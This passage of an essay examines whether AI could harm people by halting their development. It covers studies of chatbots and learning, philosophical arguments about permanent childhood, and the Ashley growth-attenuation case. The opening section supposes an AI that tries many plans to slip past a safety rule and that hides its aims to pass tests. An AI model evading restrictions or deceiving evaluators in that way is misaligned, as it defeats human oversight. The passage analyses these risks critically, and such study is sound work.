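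A rule against harming children could work in the same way. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of childhood to recognise that keeping a healthy girl at nine for ever would harm her. But the rule might fail if the AI also had a goal that favoured permanent childhood. Suppose the rule wrongly allows one in a thousand of the plans that would stop her from developing. If the AI comes across one such plan by chance, the rule will almost certainly reject it. But if the AI is pursuing that result and tries a thousand different plans, and the rule's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Carlsmith regards this tendency to find a way round a restriction as one of the two biggest problems for his approach, along with giving the restriction the right weight. A rule that judges one action at a time could also miss the slow kind of harm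 that Soares described, where every step looks acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this by training and testing an AI at each level of ability before giving it any dangerous options. He is more optimistic about this than they are, but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems more capable than humans.

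People in this debate agree that a powerful AI would know that parents want their children to grow up. They disagree about how closely an AI's concern for people has to match what people want, and about what values training gives an AI. Experiments can help with the second question, because researchers can train a model in some situations and see how it behaves in others. It is much harder to test how an AI would behave if it really could stop a child from growing up, and an AI that was hiding its aims would try to pass the test.

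## Do today's AI systems hold back the people they help?

No AI system today stops people from maturing, and researchers who study how chatbots affect their users have not reported one that plans to. But a teenager who always has a chatbot do her algebra may not learn any. If developers judge the chatbot by how satisfied she is right after using it, they may reward it for hindering her learning. Several studies have tested whether this happens, whether anyone would notice, and whether a different design would prevent it.

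### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which gave nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. The students attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In each session a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes.

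The groups differed only in how they practised. One used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A third used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give hints instead of answers. The table compares each AI group with the students who had no AI.

| Measure | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
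|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with the AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, without the AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| What students believed | They had learned as much | They had done better |

A fall of 17 per cent would turn an exam mark of 60 into about 50. Judging by the chat logs, most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it down, although it was correct only 51 per cent of the time. This may explain the fall, because they had practised very little by the time they had to solve similar problems alone.

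This supports the worry that help can raise people's performance while leaving them less able. It also shows that a developer could easily miss the damage, because the practice scores looked like a success and the students themselves noticed no loss. The loss showed up only in the exam, and people who use a chatbot at home rarely take an exam afterwards. GPT Base gave students what they asked for, with no plan to keep them ignorant, much like the short-sighted assistant that does a girl's homework every evening because she would rather play.

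GPT Tutor shows that a different design can prevent most of the harm, but we don't know which part of the design did so. The researchers told it to give hints and also supplied it with the correct solutions, so its students saw fewer mistakes. Newer models make fewer errors in school mathematics, but we can't tell from the experiment whether students who copied correct answers would have learned more. The experiment covered one subject in one school, over a short period when chatbots were still a novelty.

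### Trials in which people learned more

In several other trials, people learned more with AI than without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool they liked, and about 70 per cent of them did. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3 per cent. In a second test without AI a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead of the others' average of 50.0 per cent. They also wrote better essays without help that week, and had enjoyed the original task more.

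This result may differ from the Turkish one because of how people used the AI. Contractor and Reyes found in the chat logs that 61 per cent of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things. Another 9 per cent had it do the work for them, and 27 per cent did both. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage had gone a week later. This fits what happened with GPT Base, though it is weak evidence by itself. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated the writing may have differed from the others to begin with, and 9 per cent of the users was probably fewer than ten people. Both groups had the same time to work, so the trial doesn't show whether students with a chatbot at home would stop studying sooner.

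Making students try on their own before they can ask for help can reduce their learning, even though it is meant to protect it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this kind of restriction in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after an initial period of reading alone, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first.

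Trials in schools have had encouraging results too.

- The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran an exploratory trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from an AI model trained for teaching solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had only human tutors. Google makes the model, and the trial's human tutors were a demanding comparison.
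- In four high-school classes, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, found that students who did their homework with GPT-4 made larger gains in grammar. The students were also satisfied with it.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports better written answers in GCSE science, a subject that pupils in England take at about sixteen. The company behind the tutor paid for the evaluation. Some pupils dropped out, and the follow-up was short.

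Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. They also cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better without an AI drafting assistant after having worked with it, but junior lawyers did not. This would be worrying if it were typical, because junior lawyers have more to learn. But in another trial that Contractor and Reyes mention, adults with less education kept some of their gains when they no longer had the AI.

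Satisfaction and learning therefore don't necessarily conflict. Vanzo's students were pleased and learned more, while the students with GPT Base learned less but thought they had learned as much as the others. An AI that maximised satisfaction would teach people only if they liked being taught at least as much as having the work done for them.

### Asking for a hint and getting the answer

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) created *HumanAgencyBench* to test how far AI assistants support human agency, meaning a person's lasting ability to form aims and act on them. In one of the situations they tested, users tell the chatbot that they want to learn. They used one AI model to write messages from imaginary users and another to mark the replies of 25 assistants. There were 500 tests for each of six kinds of behaviour. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault.

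In the tests of whether assistants encourage learning, the imaginary user is typically a student who wants guidance but not the answer. One student asks why adjusted R-squared, a statistical measure, keeps falling as they add variables to a model. An assistant that asked what the measure might be penalising and suggested a small experiment scored ten, while one that explained the answer scored zero.

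The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5 per cent. The best assistant, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, scored 62.0 per cent, and OpenAI's best, GPT-5, scored 42.9 per cent. A typical reply worked through the problem in detail and then gave the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this may happen because developers optimise their models to answer questions. Unlike the students in Turkey, who asked for answers, these imaginary students had asked for help with learning, so an assistant that did as they asked would have taught them more.

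Another group of tests measures whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user. An imaginary user asks the assistant to decide something like whether to quit a job, promises to act on the reply, and gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. The average score was 39.2 per cent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, OpenAI's 26.1 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. In most replies, the assistant expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

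Low scores on decisions are harder to interpret than low scores on learning. A good friend might also say "take the job" if asked, and one piece of advice doesn't stop anyone from learning to decide. The harm would come from years of such advice, but each test has only one message and one reply. The scores for learning are less reliable, though. When two AI models scored the same replies, their agreement was 0.93 for decisions but only 0.63 for learning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as an objective measure or a league table. The newest models they name date from mid-2025, so current assistants may behave differently.

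Still, the large differences between assistants suggest that these habits depend on developers' choices. Better models do not automatically support agency more. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on tests of whether an assistant discourages people from treating it as a partner or close friend, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

### High ratings for handing over decisions

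*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. The models looked for signs that a conversation could disempower someone, which the researchers define as leading a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

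Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

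One pattern closely resembles the gradual loss of independence that Soares described. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. According to the summary of these conversations, the users did not develop an ability to communicate on their own. In other cases, people regretted the messages they had sent, and one summary includes the remark "it wasn't me".

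Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that the user had actually acted against their own values or made a judgement that wasn't their own, but above average when it showed that the user had come to believe something false.

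This is probably because people can only give a lower rating for a harm they have noticed. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but a new false belief seems true to the person who holds it. A person who never learns to write her own messages may not notice the harm either, because she can't see how she would have turned out if she had learned.

These ratings are the most direct evidence that users reward help that may leave them less able, but they don't prove it. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The classifications are also rough. They matched human judgements to within one level in over 95 per cent of cases, but on a scale of only four levels, so many conversations marked "moderate" could have been mild. Sharma and colleagues also don't count every lost skill as a harm, and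 give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, a child could depend heavily on an AI without being disempowered, as long as her beliefs were accurate and she acted on her own values.

Ratings matter more if developers train on them. During training, developers often score an assistant's replies with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen substantially if the model had favoured them. The raw ratings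 might have encouraged disempowering replies. This preference model did not, but it did little to discourage them, even when better replies were available.

Both kinds of score also cover only a single reply or conversation, which gives an assistant no clear reason to make someone dependent now so that she will be easier to please next year. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on long-term outcomes instead. That could help if the outcome were what people can do for themselves, but training on their long-term satisfaction would give the assistant the incentive to change people that Carroll and colleagues identified in systems that plan far ahead.

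### Could a whole society stop changing its mind?

AI might also slow the development of a society's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat those opinions to them, and then learn from them again. Unlike the preference lock-in described earlier, which arises because an objective rewards it, this loop only requires people to mistake their own opinions for independent evidence.

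In their mathematical model, a group of people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person collects a little evidence and tells an AI what they think. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People then treat that report as new information, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI learns from their more confident estimates, and the next report makes them more confident still. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth if

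number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

In the model, a trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the group becomes certain of something false. With a trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. The model leaves out conversations between people. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain from other sources could counteract the loop.

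They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy had an opinion on a topic from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert whose views were only a summary of the group's. In one simulation, opinions started near both ends of the scale and were bunched near one end after 200 rounds. The group ended up close to an extreme on all four topics. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, and real people might argue, lose interest or ask somebody else.

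The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what people wrote. Over about a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

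Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence, and they aren't certain why variety fell at the updates. People may also raise fewer topics with a chatbot without holding fewer opinions. The simulations are more useful for showing how little it would take for a system to have this effect, because the simulated expert had no goal of keeping anyone's views fixed and no views of its own to promote.

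## If the children were happier, what would be wrong with it?

The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base clearly lost something, because they did worse in an exam they wanted to pass. It is harder to say what a girl loses if an AI keeps her at nine for seventy years and she enjoys all of them. She doesn't fail at anything she is trying to do, and she can't miss an adult life she has never had. In the invented example, she ends up with 560 points of happiness, compared with 488 if she had grown up.

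Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A hedonist who asked an AI to maximise the girl's welfare got what they asked for. To call the result a specification failure, we need an argument that something besides her happiness matters, or that keeping her at nine has bad effects that her own score leaves out.

### Would anyone choose it?

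In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considered a life much like the girl's. Eudoxus thought that pleasure must be the good because every creature aims at it. Aristotle replied that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed the things that please children. He added that people would want to see, remember, know things and have a good character even if none of these brought them pleasure.

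We can test whether only pleasure matters by comparing two lives that each contain 560 points of happiness, one lived with a child's understanding and the other with an adult's. If only pleasure mattered, the two lives would be equally good, but most people would surely prefer the second. Aristotle credits Plato with a similar argument, that pleasure can't be the whole of what is good because a pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it. This argument doesn't establish how much wisdom is worth, so someone could accept it and still think that 72 extra points of happiness make up for never growing up.

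The people who take this test are also all adults. They have work, friends and perhaps children, and they may refuse because they don't want to lose them. A contented nine-year-old might refuse just as firmly to become an adult. Aristotle would trust the person of good character about what is really pleasant, as we trust a healthy person rather than a feverish one about whether something tastes sweet. But a hedonist would deny that preferring childhood is anything like having a fever. Adults have at least experienced both childhood and adulthood, although most remember little of how it felt to be a child.

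Aristotle has another argument that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. He thought each pleasure belongs to the activity it comes from, so nobody can have a musician's pleasure without being musical. If so, the girl misses some kinds of pleasure entirely, such as those of raising a child or finishing a long piece of work. A score out of ten can't show this, because it measures how much she enjoys her days but not what she enjoys. This argument won't persuade hedonists who care only about the amount of pleasure, but those who think some pleasures are better than others have a reason to want her to grow up.

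Aristotle also contrasts a friend, who wants what is good for us, with a flatterer, who aims at our pleasure. An AI that maximised the girl's happiness would be like the flatterer, even if it never lied to her.

### A grown man with an infant's mind

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) asks how dying can be bad for someone who won't be there to mind it. To show that people can suffer misfortunes they don't mind, he imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets his few remaining desires, and he is happy with a full stomach and a dry nappy. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old.

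Nagel argues that a person's good or bad fortune depends on his history and possibilities as well as on how he feels at the moment. A man whose friends despise him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Someone who cheerfully spends his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants has wasted it. Similarly, we pity the injured man because we compare him with "the person he was, and the person he could be now".

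Only half of that comparison applies to the girl, because she was never an adult. Nagel says explicitly that an ordinary contented infant isn't unfortunate. But he also counts the cancellation of the man's "natural adult development" as part of the catastrophe, and an AI that keeps a girl at nine cancels her development into the woman she could have been at forty.

An unrealised possibility can't be enough on its own to make something a misfortune, because everyone has countless possibilities that come to nothing. The girl could also have been a concert pianist, and it is no tragedy if she isn't. Nagel accepts that only some unrealised possibilities count as misfortunes, but he doesn't settle where the limit lies. He points out that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and that it wouldn't be one for us if all humans were naturally blind. Wherever the limit is, never growing up should clearly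 count as a misfortune, because the girl would have grown up if the AI had left her alone.

The mole raises a harder question about later generations. Suppose the AI changes human genes once, so that bodies and minds stop developing at nine without further intervention, and it produces new children artificially. A thousand years later, nobody alive has ever met an adult. A child born then is much more like the mole, and it is less clear that she has lost anything. The AI may have mostly wronged the children alive at the time of the change, or humanity as a whole.

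A hedonist might also ask who the victim is, since the adult never exists. The victim is the girl, who would have become that adult. Nagel accepts that people who are never born can't be deprived of anything. Beethoven had no children, for example, and this was no misfortune for the children he might have had. But the girl already exists, and Nagel says that one person's possible lives can branch from a shared beginning. Her two futures branch from her ninth birthday, and she is the same person in both.

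Someone could doubt this for the baby in Soares's example, who has no memories or plans connecting her with the adult she would become. But if the size of a loss depended on such connections, a baby kept at ten months would lose less than a girl kept at nine years, although the baby would miss more of life. That seems backwards, and we can avoid it by treating the baby and the adult as one continuing human life, whatever she remembers.

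Nagel shows what follows if we deny that things can be bad for people who never notice them, though he doesn't prove the denial wrong. A consistent hedonist has to say that the injured man is no worse off if he is as happy as before, and that secret betrayal does no harm. Anyone who finds those conclusions harder to believe than hedonism itself has a reason to think that the contented girl has lost something.

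### Rights held in trust

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar loss in terms of rights. As *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains, he divided children's rights into two groups. Dependency rights are rights to food, clothing, shelter, care and protection. Rights-in-trust are an adult's rights to make choices, which others must protect until the child is old enough to use them. Feinberg's example is the right to walk, which somebody would violate by cutting off a baby's legs, even though the baby can't walk yet.

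An AI could meet all the girl's dependency rights better than her parents could and still take away her rights-in-trust. But it might seem that if those rights become hers only when she grows up, and she never grows up, the AI hasn't taken away any right she had. By this reasoning, the AI would wrong her if it let her become an adult with few choices, but not if it prevented her from becoming an adult at all.

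The same defence would fail for a lawyer who holds a boy's inheritance in trust until he turns 21. The lawyer can't satisfy the terms by making sure the boy never reaches that age, because the boy already has a claim to the money, although he can't spend it yet. If the girl likewise already has a claim to her future choices, the AI violates it on the day it stops her growth, even though no adult will ever complain.

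The natural reason to think she has this claim now is that growing up is good for her, but then her interest in growing up provides most of the justification and the right adds little. Millum makes a general objection of this kind in *No right to an open future*. He finds no compelling argument for a distinct right to an open future, and says that any justified claims made in its name can rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. His objection has force here, because a hedonist who denied that growing up was in the girl's interest would also deny that anyone was holding adult choices in trust for her.

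Feinberg's idea still helps with the contented nine-year-old who says she never wants to be ten, a problem that Christiano's safeguard left open. For Feinberg, a trustee protects a child's future choices partly against the child herself, so her refusal doesn't release the AI from its duty. His idea also differs from the reward for keeping options open, which favoured remaining a child because a child could always grow up later. A trustee keeps choices for someone who will one day use them, so an AI that never let the child use them would fail as a trustee.

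### What is good about being a child

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Samantha Brennan argue that childhood has goods of its own, which matter whether or not they help to produce a successful adult. On their view, childhood is more than preparation for adult life, though the earlier arguments could make it sound like only that. Brennan's examples include free, imaginative play. Gheaus emphasises how readily children imagine, experiment and learn, and thinks that adults tend to lose some of these abilities. If they are right, growing up involves a real loss, and an AI that kept a girl at the age of nine might preserve something her parents would be sorry to see go.

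Whether this favours permanent childhood depends on whether extra years of the same goods keep adding as much to a life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goods of childhood add 10 points in the first decade and half as much in each decade after that, and that the goods of adulthood follow the same pattern. Seven decades of childhood come to about 20 points, while two decades of childhood followed by five of adulthood come to about 34. But if every decade of childhood added 11 points and every decade of adulthood 10, permanent childhood would come to 77 points and the mixed life to 72. Gheaus and Brennan give a reason to protect childhood while it lasts, but concluding that it should last for ever requires a further assumption about how much each extra decade adds.

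Sarah Hannan argues nearly the opposite, that being a child is bad for children overall. She says they reason poorly about what to do, have no settled identity, need other people to control them, and are extremely vulnerable to those people. An AI could make the girl safe and cheerful without changing most of this. The girl would never have a settled idea of who she was, and the AI would control her for as long as she lived.

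Hannan's view that childhood is bad for children gives a direct reason to object to permanent childhood. But it also seems to give an AI a good reason to turn a toddler into a capable adult overnight, if it could. Most parents would be appalled by that too. Gheaus and Brennan can explain why, since the toddler would lose the goods of childhood. A sensible objection to keeping children from growing up therefore has to allow that childhood is valuable, and that it is still good to grow out of it.

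Comparing childhood with adulthood may be confused. Patrick Tomlin asks whether children are more like saplings or caterpillars. A sapling is a small tree, and we judge it by the standards we use for trees. A caterpillar is so unlike a butterfly that it would be silly to fault it for being unable to fly. Tomlin argues that children do worse if we judge them by the same standards as adults, and that we can't compare the two at all if we use different standards.

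On the sapling view, the AI has made the girl worse off by keeping her at nine. The caterpillar view implies that the AI's calculation was meaningless, because a child's happiness and a woman's can't be measured on one scale. If so, the AI loses its reason for stopping her growth, but a critic also can't say that her years at nine are worse than adult years would have been.

A critic could still object that much of a good childhood consists of growing. Learning to read, being trusted with a door key and outgrowing a fear of dogs are all good things in a child's life, and they can happen only to a child who is changing. If the AI kept the girl exactly as she was, she would lose much of what Gheaus and Brennan value in childhood, as well as her adulthood.

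### What a hedonist can still say

A hedonist can admit that the frozen child horrifies them but deny that this proves anything. Nobody has met a child who was happier because they stopped developing. When a real child's development stalls, the cause is often illness or neglect, and the child suffers. Those cases may have shaped our reaction, which we then apply to an imaginary case without any suffering. This is a fair objection to relying on gut reactions, but it weakens Nagel's argument less, because his argument also relies on ordinary cases such as betrayal.

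Hedonists can also object to permanent childhood on their own terms, because other people's happiness counts too. Suppose the girl's parents live for another forty years, and each is 1 point a year less happy because she never grows up. Together they lose 80 points, more than the 72 she gains. She will also never have children. If she would have had a daughter with a life like her own, and missing happiness counts as a loss, roughly another 488 points are lost. A society with no new adults would eventually have no parents, doctors or inventors, and would lose the happiness they would have brought to others.

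A powerful AI could remove most of these harms. It could do the doctors' work, create new children without parents, and alter the feelings of people who grieved. The hedonist would then have to say either that nothing was wrong or that the AI had still missed something. Many people would think editing the parents' grief made matters worse, but a hedonist can't count it as a loss if the parents end up happier.

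A better hedonist argument is that the AI could be mistaken. Nobody knows how a person would feel after seventy years as a nine-year-old, and the AI's measure of happiness might be wrong. Her years at nine might really be worth nothing, perhaps because she has learned to report a happiness she doesn't feel. If the chance of that is above about 13 per cent, growing up has the higher expected total happiness. And if every human mind had stopped at nine, there would be no adults to check the measure, discover the mistake and correct the AI's objective.

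This gives even a hedonist a good reason not to stop human development while there is any serious doubt. But the reason gets weaker as the AI gets better at measuring happiness, and it doesn't imply that the girl herself is owed an adult life. That claim requires a view like Aristotle's or Nagel's, on which more than feelings can matter to her.

### A child whose growth doctors stopped

In 2004, doctors in Seattle began to limit the growth of a six-year-old girl, known publicly only as Ashley, because her parents thought it would give her a better life. *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (Gunther and Diekema, 2006) is an account of the case by her endocrinologist and the ethics consultant.

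Doctors diagnosed Ashley with static encephalopathy, brain damage that doesn't get worse, but never found its cause. At six she had not developed beyond the level of an infant. She couldn't sit up, walk or use language, and was fed through a stomach tube. She smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection. The specialists expected no significant improvement. She lived at home with her parents and two healthy siblings.

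She then showed signs of early puberty and grew from average length for her age to the 75th percentile in six months. Her parents feared that they would eventually be unable to lift her and have to put her care "in the hands of strangers". They asked for treatment to keep her small, and for the removal of her womb and breast buds. The hospital's ethics committee met the family and agreed that limiting her growth and removing her womb were ethically appropriate. Gunther and Diekema's account left out the breast buds, but the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital says girl's surgery lacked OK* reported that surgeons removed them.

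The treatment used oestrogen. At normal pubertal levels, oestrogen first speeds up growth and later closes the growth plates, where bones lengthen. At much higher doses, it slows growth and closes the plates early. Ashley received 400 micrograms a day through the skin. After a little more than a year, she was close to her final size and the doctors had seen no complications. Gunther and Diekema guessed that a boy of average size who began treatment at five might end up as much as 60 centimetres shorter and more than 45 kilograms lighter than he would have been without it.

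The treatment kept Ashley small by making her bones mature sooner. It would also have caused breast development and bleeding from the womb, and the bleeding was one of the medical reasons for a hysterectomy. Relias Media's *Hospital* says that her parents also wanted to spare her the discomfort of menstruation and of breasts that would get in the way of harnesses and lifting equipment. Disability Scoop's *Stunting Growth 'Ethically Acceptable' For Some With Disabilities, Group Says* reports that they thought she would be less vulnerable to abuse if she didn't mature sexually.

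Gunther and Diekema asked whether being small would benefit or harm Ashley. They expected a lighter child to be moved more often, to have fewer medical complications, to be held directly instead of by a hoist, and to join more family outings. She might also live at home for longer. The main medical risk was blood clots, which was hard to estimate because most of what doctors knew about such treatment came from treating tall adolescent girls. Ashley would never have a job or a romantic relationship, and they wrote that "it is hard to imagine how being smaller would be socially disadvantageous" to such a person. They thought being treated like a small child might even suit her better.

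### The objections, and what happened later

The case caused an uproar. Washington Protection & Advocacy System, a disability rights organisation, investigated and found that the hospital had broken state law by performing the hysterectomy without a court order (*Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"*, 2007). The investigators blamed a failure of communication. The hospital accepted the finding and agreed to appoint someone with a disability rights perspective to its ethics committee.

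Other critics objected to the treatment itself. In Disability Scoop's *'Ashley Treatment' Violates Disability Rights*, Curt Decker of the National Disability Rights Network objected to doctors and guardians removing parts of a child's body based on assumptions about her awareness and quality of life. The professional association AAIDD has opposed the treatment since 2007. Its board adopted its latest statement, *Growth Attenuation*, in May 2026. The statement says that observers can badly underestimate the minds of children who can't control their movements, and that all children can learn. It also calls the treatment a medical answer to a social problem, since better support at home would let families care for a full-sized adult.

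In 2010 the Seattle Growth Attenuation and Ethics Working Group published its conclusions in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. Its twenty members included doctors, lawyers, philosophers, relatives and people with disabilities. They couldn't reach a consensus, but they settled on a "moral compromise" under which limiting growth could be ethically acceptable for some children with profound disabilities. They wanted safeguards so that a parent's request alone would not be enough. They also recommended that doctors register and study the treatment. This recommendation relieved one commentator, who explained in The Hastings Center's *Attenuated Thoughts* that they had turned down a place in the group for fear of being torn apart by the issue.

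Looking back after twenty years in *Ashley Revisited*, Diekema estimates that at least several hundred children have had the treatment. Controversy and legal threats led some hospitals to offer it quietly and others, including his own, not to offer it at all, so nobody has rigorously studied the results. AAIDD also knows of no studies that have tracked these children. Ashley is now 28 and lives at home, where her parents say she is thriving. They know her better than anyone, but they also chose the treatment, and nobody can say how she would have done at full size.

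Diekema now calls the case a "tragic choice" in which every option had some moral drawback. He accepts that doctors judge a person's mind largely by what the person can express, and that this may need to change as better tests appear. He objects to calling Ashley "Peter Pan" or "frozen in time", because the aim was to make her life better as she grew older, not to keep her childish. That was the doctors' aim, but their 2006 argument relied on the claim that she would always have a young child's mind.

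### Why the reasons don't carry over

The reasons that persuaded the doctors depended on facts about Ashley that aren't true of most children.

| | Ashley, as her doctors saw her | A typical nine-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Mental development | No significant improvement expected | Would continue into adulthood |
| What the intervention stops | Growth in size, and parts of puberty | Her whole development |
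| Why staying small might help | Others can lift her and care for her at home | Little reason, as she can move and later care for herself |
| Adult choices she loses | None that they thought she could ever make | Work, love, children and everything else she might choose |

Nagel's argument helps explain why people could defend Ashley's treatment and still condemn the frozen child. If the doctors were right about her prospects, limiting her height did not deprive her of an adult mind, because she was never going to have one. If they underestimated her, which AAIDD fears is easy to do, they may have taken away more than they knew. The dispute is therefore partly about what was possible for her. But some critics would object even if everyone agreed on that, because they think nobody should alter a disabled person's body to make her easier to look after.

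Doctors have limited the growth of healthy children too. From the 1950s they gave oestrogen to girls they expected to become very tall, and most studies that Gunther and Diekema review reported a height reduction of 2 to 10 centimetres. According to *Looking back in time*, the practice became accepted in many countries without a randomised trial of whether it worked. The girls still became adults in every other way, so this is a much smaller intervention than keeping someone at age nine. But it shows how a welfare argument can go out of date. Demand fell as people became more relaxed about tall women, and researchers later raised concerns about the fertility of women treated as girls.

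Ashley's parents worried about lifting her, but a powerful AI could surely lift an adult. It could care for her at home, take her on outings and move her as often as she liked, whatever her size, so the main benefits of being small would disappear.

Gunther and Diekema reasoned that a person whose mind would always be a young child's had little to lose by staying small. If an AI first stopped a healthy girl's mind from developing, she would fit that description too, and each later step, such as stopping her body from growing or making all her decisions, might look harmless or even kind. To rule this out, an AI must judge her losses against what was possible for her before it interfered.

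## Which changes in a person should an AI allow, and which may it prevent?

Without intervention, a nine-year-old girl could become a woman of forty, and later a woman of eighty with dementia. An AI that allowed every change that would have happened without it would allow both. But almost everyone would want it to leave her adolescence alone and to prevent her dementia if it could. Allowing every natural change is therefore also a mistake.

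Adolescence and dementia both alter what a person wants, how they think and whom they trust, so an AI needs some way to tell them apart. One approach is to ask whether a change in someone's values is legitimate, meaning that it came about in a way that gives the new values authority. For example, a cult or ten years of reading and prayer can make someone devout, but most people would respect the new faith only if it came from the reading and prayer.

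An AI could judge a change by whether it is natural, whether the person approves of it beforehand, whether she approves afterwards, or whether she chose it and could have turned back. The table gives rough answers for five changes. Some of these answers are debatable, but no single test gives the results most people seem to want.

| Change | Most people would | Natural? | Approves beforehand? | Approves afterwards? | Chose it and could turn back? |
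|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescence | Allow it | Yes | Often not | Usually | No |
| Dementia | Prevent it | Yes | No | Perhaps, if contented | No |
| Addiction | Prevent it | Partly | No | Sometimes | Less and less |
| Religious conversion | Allow it, if free | Hard to say | Often not | Usually | Yes, unless coerced |
| Grief | Allow it | Yes | No | Usually | No |

### Nature and the earlier self

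A rule that an AI must allow natural changes would make it allow dementia and most addictions, if "natural" means "would have happened without the AI". A rule that it must allow healthy changes works better, since adolescence is part of healthy development and dementia is a disease. But doctors call dementia a disease partly because it is bad for people, so the AI would be relying on somebody's earlier judgement about which changes are bad. If "healthy" only meant typical of the species, the rule would fail in a world where an AI had stopped everyone's growth at age nine a thousand years ago, because staying a child would count as healthy.

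An AI could ask people beforehand which changes they want it to prevent. This works well for dementia, which few people of sixty would welcome, but badly for religious conversion. A committed atheist might ask an AI to make sure she never becomes a nun. If she began to believe after years of honest thought, the AI would have to talk her out of it. Grief is difficult too, because recovering from it is also a change. A new widow may be certain that she never wants to miss her husband less, and an AI that held her to this would keep her grief as painful after ten years as it was in the first week.

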